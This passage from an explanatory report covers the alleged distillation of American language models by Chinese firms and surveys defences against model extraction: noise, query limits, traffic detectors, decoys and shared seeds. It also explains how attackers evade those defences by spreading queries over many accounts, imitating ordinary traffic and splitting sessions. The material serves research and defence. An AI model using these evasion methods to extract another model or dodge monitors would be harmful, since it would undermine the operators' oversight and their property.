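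China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusations on the companies' behalf, calling them "groundless and legally unsound". It also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by mid-September China was threatening countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models.

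### How much the answers contributed

The agencies claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development work. Anthropic makes a slightly weaker claim, that the companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it supports limits on chip exports to China, and if distillation explains the Chinese companies' progress, that progress is not evidence that the limits have failed. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, also concluded that engineering alone did not produce China's apparent gains in efficiency.

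Distillation is attractive because the answers cost little compared with the training they could plausibly replace. If each answer had about 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges reported in February would contain about 16 billion tokens of answers. At $15 per million tokens, the list price for output from Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models, they would cost about $240,000. Those 16 billion tokens are only about a thousandth of a pre-training set of 15 trillion tokens, but thousands of times more than a typical hand-written fine-tuning set. They couldn't replace pre-training, but they could plausibly replace much of the expensive work that comes after it, in which developers teach a model to reason, write code and use tools.

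The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company learned. The agencies report that MiniMax also used Claude's coding tool for its own programming, and those requests may look much like training requests in a log. Distillers may also discard many of the answers they collect.

Some of the agencies' details are also hard to reconcile. They write that DeepSeek used a list of American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, before any Claude model on the list, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the stated period. The agencies may mean later updates of R1 and V3, but then their dates are wrong. Moonshot could have used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as the agencies claim. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, five weeks before K3's release, so its answers could have affected only the last stage of training.

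The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had written that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research. The advisory gives no estimate of how much the data would add to the cost.

According to Kratsios's memo, the copies appear to perform comparably on "select benchmarks", which fits the 2023 finding that imitation models can seem more capable than they are. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the American models' answers and compare the results. Only the accused companies could run it, and they deny training on those answers. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

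### Theft, breach of contract or competition

Google calls unauthorised distillation intellectual property theft and a violation of its terms of service. The violation is easier to support, because the major American providers' terms forbid customers to use answers to build competing models, and doing so is a breach of contract. Theft is harder to establish, because the customer has paid for the answers and the provider still has its model. Copyright gives providers little protection, since a US appeals court ruled in 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify. Trade secret law might protect reasoning that a provider deliberately hides, but the provider would have to show that the distiller obtained it by improper means.

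The fraudulent accounts make Anthropic's complaint stronger than one about an ordinary breach of terms. If Anthropic is right, the companies lied about who they were to get a service it had refused to sell them. That would be wrong whether or not distillation is acceptable, and Anthropic itself describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method.

People who see this copying as normal competition reply that American companies also learned from other people's work without asking. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's complaint beside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. The comparison weakens Anthropic's moral position but doesn't make it lawful to use false accounts.

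Political statements sometimes blur these distinctions. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood said that all the major American AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. He cited a February report in which Google had blamed private firms and researchers worldwide. The September advisory lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI had released that model's weights for anyone to download and use, so distilling it requires no false account and breaks no access restriction.

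Contracts also bind only the people who agree to them. A company can buy records of other customers' conversations with a model without opening an account, and Martindale describes this route as harder to stop than direct requests. Answers that users post on the web can end up in a competitor's training data even if nobody intended to copy the model.

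## Noise, privacy budgets, query limits and detection on model interfaces

Lawsuits and account closures come after a model has been copied, so operators also look for technical ways to limit what its answers reveal. Designers of smart cards and web servers faced a similar problem, but most of their solutions depend on properties of cipher keys that a language model's secrets lack.

Cryptographers' best solution was to replace the key before an attacker had learned enough about it. A new random key works as well as the old one and takes almost no computation to generate. Replacing a model's weights requires another training run, and if the company trains on the same text, the new model may memorise the same passages. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but the new version has to give the same instructions, so an attacker's reconstruction of the old one stays mostly correct.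 The exception is a password or access code in the prompt, which the operator can replace with an unrelated one.

Payment cards also limit how often they use each key, but a public model would reach a similar limit almost immediately. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights might answer a billion requests a day, with 500 tokens per answer. At up to 17 bits per token, its answers could carry as many bits in about three hours as its weights contain. Nearly all of those bits concern the users' questions, but the operator can't prove that by counting queries.

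Masking would require the server to split the weights into random shares and calculate on the shares. Multiplying two secret numbers takes four ordinary multiplications with two shares and nine with three, and the nonlinear steps take more computation. Masking would stop only someone who measures the chips, because the server has to combine the shares to produce the answer the customer sees. Padding and separate caches suit a model service better, but they also leave the content of the answers unchanged.

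### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy offers a limit that holds for any method of attack. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's records and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ.

Here δ is a small allowance for exceptions to the limit that ε sets.

Suppose a company answers questions about how many of its customers' emails mention a lawsuit. The true count is 101 with Anna's email and 100 without it. The server adds a random error, typically about 10, from a distribution whose height falls by a factor of e^0.1 for each unit of distance from the centre. Any published number is then at most e^0.1 (about 1.105) times as likely with Anna's email as without it, so ε is 0.1.

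If the server adds new random noise to every answer, someone who asks the same question 10,000 times and averages the results can tell whether the true value is 100 or 101. Composition theorems bound the total privacy loss over many answers. The simplest one adds up the values of ε, so for 100 answers with ε = 0.1 each, the bound is ε = 10.

The advanced composition theorem usually gives a lower total for long series, and its reasoning uses the attacker's running score from the first section. Measured with natural logarithms, each answer can move the score by at most 0.1. It would reach 10 only if all 100 answers moved it as far as possible in the same direction. The average rise is at most ε(e^ε − 1), or 0.0105 per answer, which comes to 1.05. The theorem then adds an allowance for luck that grows with the square root of the number of answers, k:

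total ε = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For δ = 10⁻⁶ the allowance is 5.26, so the total is about 6.3.

| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Simple addition | Advanced composition, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 158 |

The advanced formula gives the lower total for 35 or more answers. But at a total of 6.3, one person's data can still change the odds of an outcome by a factor of about 550, and a total of 27 offers no real protection. To keep the total at 1 over a million answers, the company could allow only about 0.00018 for each, and the typical error in its email count would rise from 10 to about 5,400.

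### Noise in training and noise on answers

A model developer can add the noise during training. At each step, the training program calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the sum before updating the weights. Each step uses some of the privacy budget, but training ends after a known number of steps, so the total is limited. Nothing computed later from the finished weights, including answers to users, uses any more of the budget, so the protection holds for any number of queries.

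The privacy guarantee covers one record at a time, so copies weaken it. If ε is 1 and a person's letter appears in eight records, the limit for the letter is 8, which means that including the letter can make an output up to about 3,000 times as likely. The noise also harms the model, as the tests of a supplier's backdoor showed. *Beyond Indistinguishability* used extraction ratings to show that a model can still reproduce a passage word for word if the passage would be predictable without training on it.

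Alternatively, the developer trains the model normally and adds noise to each answer. Every answer uses up some of the privacy budget, and once the budget is gone, the operator has to stop answering or accept a weaker guarantee. An operator can't give each customer a separate budget and keep the same guarantee, because customers can share their answers. This approach may suit a research database that answers a few hundred questions, but not a chat service with millions of users.

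Neither noise added during training nor noise added to answers protects the weights. The privacy guarantee from training noise would still hold if the developer published the weights, so extracting them does not break it. Noise on answers, when set to hide one record among millions, leaves the model's general behaviour visible, which is what someone copying the model wants.

Hiding a whole system prompt with differential privacy would make the prompt nearly useless, because the model would have to answer almost the same way whatever the prompt contained.

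### What output noise costs honest users

An operator can still add noise without any formal guarantee, to make an attack need more queries. In the counting attack from the first section, the attacker needed 54,000 yes-or-no answers to detect a shift from 50% to 51%. To raise that number tenfold by reversing answers at random, a server would have to reverse about 34% of every customer's answers.

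Independent errors average out over repeated queries. A server could avoid this by calculating the error from the question itself, so that repeating the question returns the same error. An attacker would then have to reword the question. *Model Privacy* (2025) sets out a theoretical framework for measuring how well such attacks and defences work, and analyses the trade-off between protecting a model and keeping it useful. Carlini and colleagues, who recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, expected that enough noise on the scores would stop their attack but could also make the models less useful. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) had suggested that operators of simpler classifiers might also have to give up accuracy to prevent extraction, because one defence it analysed failed against ordinary learning algorithms.

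Hiding log-probabilities is less disruptive because it leaves the text of the answers unchanged, though developers can no longer use the probabilities to measure a model's confidence. By the estimate given earlier, it made mapping a model's output plane about 40 times as expensive. It does little against distillation, which needs only text.

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) compared several defences against distillation through text. The attacker sent 500 questions on medicine, finance or law to GPT-4.1 and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the answers. The first column of figures shows how often the copy agreed with GPT-4.1 on five sets of test questions, and the second shows how much accuracy honest users lost.

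| Defence | Copy's agreement with the original | Accuracy lost by honest users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 0% |
| Noise on outputs | 42.6% | 2.1% |
| Hidden watermark | 43.1% | 4.8% |
| PRADA, which looks for unusual series of queries | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| HoneypotNet, which alters the model to trap copiers | 42.4% | 1.5% |
| Planted decoys | 37.8% | 0% |

Noise reduced accuracy for honest users more than it reduced the copy's agreement with the original model. On one set of financial questions, it raised that agreement from 28.4% to 33.7%. Dai and Dong's decoys did best, and a later part of this section explains how they work.

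A server can also make users do more computing for suspicious queries. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes a scheme in which the user's computer must solve a puzzle before reading an answer. The puzzle gets harder the more the query reveals, as measured with tools from differential privacy. The scheme increased an attacker's computing work by up to 100 times and an ordinary user's by up to two times. The answers stay exact, so an attacker who can do the extra computing still gets everything.

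### Limits per account

Most services limit how many queries an account can send, but this works only if the attacker can't easily open more accounts. The 54,000 queries of the counting attack would come to two or three per account if they were spread over the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's February report.

Carlini and colleagues considered limiting only the number of logit-bias queries for any one prompt. To stop an attacker with several accounts, the server would have to pool every customer's queries, which creates its own privacy risk. The operator would also have to choose a limit unrelated to the model's width, or the limit would reveal it.

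Detectors that watch one account at a time have the same weakness. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, point out that an attacker with hundreds of accounts can make each one look like an ordinary customer's.

### Pooling weak evidence about the attacker

A defender can also add up weak signals. One question from a distiller usually looks like anyone else's, but a thousand may differ slightly on average from a thousand ordinary ones. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) built a detector on this idea in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*.

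The detector converts each question into a vector, so that questions with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then compares a window of 1,500 incoming questions with samples of past honest traffic, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the honest sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

Suppose questions in an honest sample have an average similarity of 0.50. A window of honest questions would also average 0.50 internally and 0.50 against the sample, which gives a result of 0. A distiller's questions might be more similar to each other, at 0.60, and less similar to the sample, at 0.45, which gives 0.20. The researchers set the alarm level at the value that 95% of comparisons between pairs of honest samples stayed below, so the defender needs no examples of attacks.

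They tested it on 14 pairings of attack questions with ordinary ones, drawn from four kinds of attack.

| Share of the window from the attacker | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The best rival at the 5% level caught 70.5% of those windows but also flagged 14.2% of honest ones. In a test on five of the pairings, increasing the window size from 100 to 1,500 questions raised the detector's catch rate from 1.2% to 74.4% on windows with a 5% attack share.

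Even a false-alarm rate of 0.3% produces many false alarms on a large service. A billion queries a day would fill about 667,000 windows of 1,500 queries and set off about 2,000 false alarms. If attack traffic made up 10% of the queries in one window out of every 10,000, the detector would also raise about 62 true alarms a day, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real.

An attacker who knows about the detector can choose questions that resemble ordinary traffic. In one test, this lowered detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the copy's accuracy at judging film reviews from 76% to 67%. The detector still flagged every window with an attack share of 10% or more.

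Old attack traffic in the honest sample is a more serious problem. When attack questions made up 1% of the sample, detection at the 5% level fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. At 5% contamination, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows but only 0.3% of windows with a 5% attack share, because the windows with attack traffic now looked normal. An operator whose service has already been the target of a long distillation campaign may not have a clean sample.

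### Planted decoys

Some distillation programs choose their next question from names and terms in the previous answer. Dai and Dong's defence uses this to steer such programs towards useless knowledge. For each subject, they collected 1,500 true facts, such as facts about obsolete medical theories, that don't help with the tasks a copier cares about. Each fact mentions three others.

The server scores how suspicious each question is from its length, words such as "define" and "explain", and how long the session has lasted. Once the score passes a threshold, the server adds a sentence mentioning a decoy topic to each answer. The distiller's program asks about that topic, and the reply mentions more decoys. In a test with 200 medical questions, the server began luring the program at the fifth question, and the program then used about 90% of its remaining questions on decoys. The copy's agreement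 with GPT-4.1 on one medical exam fell from 62.3% to 54.1%.

None of 8,242 legitimate questions set off the decoys. If the questions were independent, the true false-alarm rate would be below about one in 2,700 with 95% confidence. But the questions came from exam-style test sets, which may not resemble a real customer's long session. For heavy legitimate users, Dai and Dong report only that 95% of suspicion scores were at or below 0.57, so it is unknown how many of the remaining 5% reached the threshold of 0.6.

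The threshold is hard to set. At 0.5, the server wrongly flagged 1.3% of questions from honest users. At 0.7, luring started only at the 115th question, and the copy agreed with the original as often as it did without any defence.

An attacker can defeat the method more directly by splitting the questions over several sessions, because the suspicion score resets each time. The loss in agreement shrank from 8.2 points to 3.9 with five sessions and to 1.1 with 20, and a loss of 1.1 is within the random variation between runs. The decoys also had almost no effect on attackers who worked through a fixed list of questions.

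### Answers that repeat across accounts

Diao and colleagues make extra accounts less useful without changing the quality of each answer. A starting number called the seed determines the random numbers a language model uses to choose its tokens. Normally every answer gets a new seed. In their scheme, the server sorts questions into topics and sets the seed from the topic and the number of questions the account has already asked about it.

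No account gets the same seed twice, so each user sees as much variety in the answers as before. But all accounts share one seed for their first question on a topic and another for their second. If 50 accounts each ask the same question once, they all get the same answer, and the distiller has one example instead of 50. Diao and colleagues prove that in the simplest version, where the questions play no role, adding accounts doesn't improve the distiller's statistical guarantee.

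In the language model experiment, Qwen3.5, a large open model, answered ten wordings of each training question, and smaller models were then trained on the answers. Questions on the same topic shared a seed only 70% of the time, to imitate an imperfect topic sorter.

| Test | Student | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on coupled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
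| School maths | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Competition maths | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| Competition maths | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Programming | Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The defence removed 19% to 44% of what the students would have gained without it. In a similar test with image generators, coupling at the 70% level barely harmed the student, and severe damage appeared only at 90% and above.

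A distiller can avoid the coupling by sending all questions on one topic through a single account, or by asking each account about different topics. The first method concentrates the traffic, which makes per-account limits more effective. The second works best for copying a broad range of abilities. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no formal security against a distiller who adapts. Honest users with one account lose nothing, but an organisation running large evaluations over many accounts would get less varied answers.

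### The same defences against several attacks

Researchers usually test a new defence against attacks they choose themselves. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) provides a common benchmark. Its defence tests used the 72-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 as the original and the 7-billion-weight version as the copy, with 1,000 queries per attack.

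The first attack in the table below trains the copy on answers to a fixed list of natural questions. The second generates its own questions from templates and earlier answers, and the third trains the copy to prefer the original's answers to its own. The detector figures are the share of attack batches flagged, and all other figures are changes in the copy's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Defence | Fixed list | Generated questions | Preference training |
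|---|---|---|---|
| MMD detector | 0% flagged | 100% flagged | not tested |
| SEAT detector | 5% flagged | 100% flagged | not tested |
| PRADA detector | 5% flagged | 0% flagged | not tested |
| Antidistillation sampling, which favours tokens that mislead a student | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| DOGe, which retrains the model to give less instructive answers | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Trace Rewriting, which rewords each answer | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

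None of these defences had a large effect on more than one attack. The MMD detector, which had done so well in June, missed every batch of natural questions. The benchmark's batches held only 50 questions, so the misses fit the earlier finding that weak signals are hard to detect in short windows. The false-alarm rates are almost uninformative because they rest on four honest batches. MMD flagged none of the four, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 50%.

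The small distillation effects in the table may understate what these defences would do against a more successful distiller, because the copies learned so little from the original's answers that there was little for a defence to prevent. The copy trained on the fixed list scored −0.019 for similarity to the original's answers, on a scale where randomly paired texts score about zero. In a separate test with Llama models, a copy trained this way was 60.7% accurate with 100 questions and 60.5% accurate with 10,000.

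Liu, Zhao and colleagues also tested ways to prove afterwards that someone has copied a model. Three of them hide a statistical pattern in the model's answers that a copy should inherit. For one, the test gave a probability of about 3 in 100 million that chance alone explained the pattern in a copy, but the figure was almost the same for a copy trained on unmarked answers, so the test must have been reacting to something other than the mark. Another method, DuFFin, compares a suspect model's answers to a set of test questions with the original's. It ranked the real copy above a model that was not a copy in only two of 12 pairings, which is worse than guessing. The model that agreed most with the original was a smaller Qwen2.5 chat model, included as a control that was not a copy.

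### A limit on watching queries

Better detectors might close some of these gaps, but Karchmer proved in 2023 that, under certain assumptions, no efficient detector can stop every attacker by watching queries alone while meeting a basic requirement to let honest customers use the model freely. The result applies to any defence that analyses the pattern of a customer's queries and cuts off those who seem to be extracting the model.

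The proof constructs attackers whose queries look like an honest customer's to anyone without a secret key. It builds on covert learning, a technique Canetti and Karchmer introduced in 2021. The attacker hides the useful questions behind what looks like random noise, much as encryption hides a message, and uses the key to recover the useful information from the answers.

The result depends on the difficulty of a problem called learning parity with noise. Someone picks a secret string of bits and gives out clues about whether random selections of those bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. Anyone could find the secret by solving linear equations if all the clues were correct, but no known method is fast for long secrets when some are wrong. Karchmer assumed the problem stays hard even for attackers with much more computing time than cryptographers usually allow.

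The theorem covers models that a decision tree of moderate size can compute, where a manageable set of yes-or-no questions about the input determines the answer. Karchmer extended covert learning to honest queries whose features vary independently, but only for functions that depend on very few features. If the assumption about noisy parities holds, the theorem rules out a general guarantee for detectors. It does not show how to distil a chat model unnoticed, because words in a real question depend heavily on each other and a language model is far more complex than such a tree. Detectors can still catch the less careful methods that distillers use now. The theorem does not cover defences that change the answers, such as noise, decoys and shared seeds.
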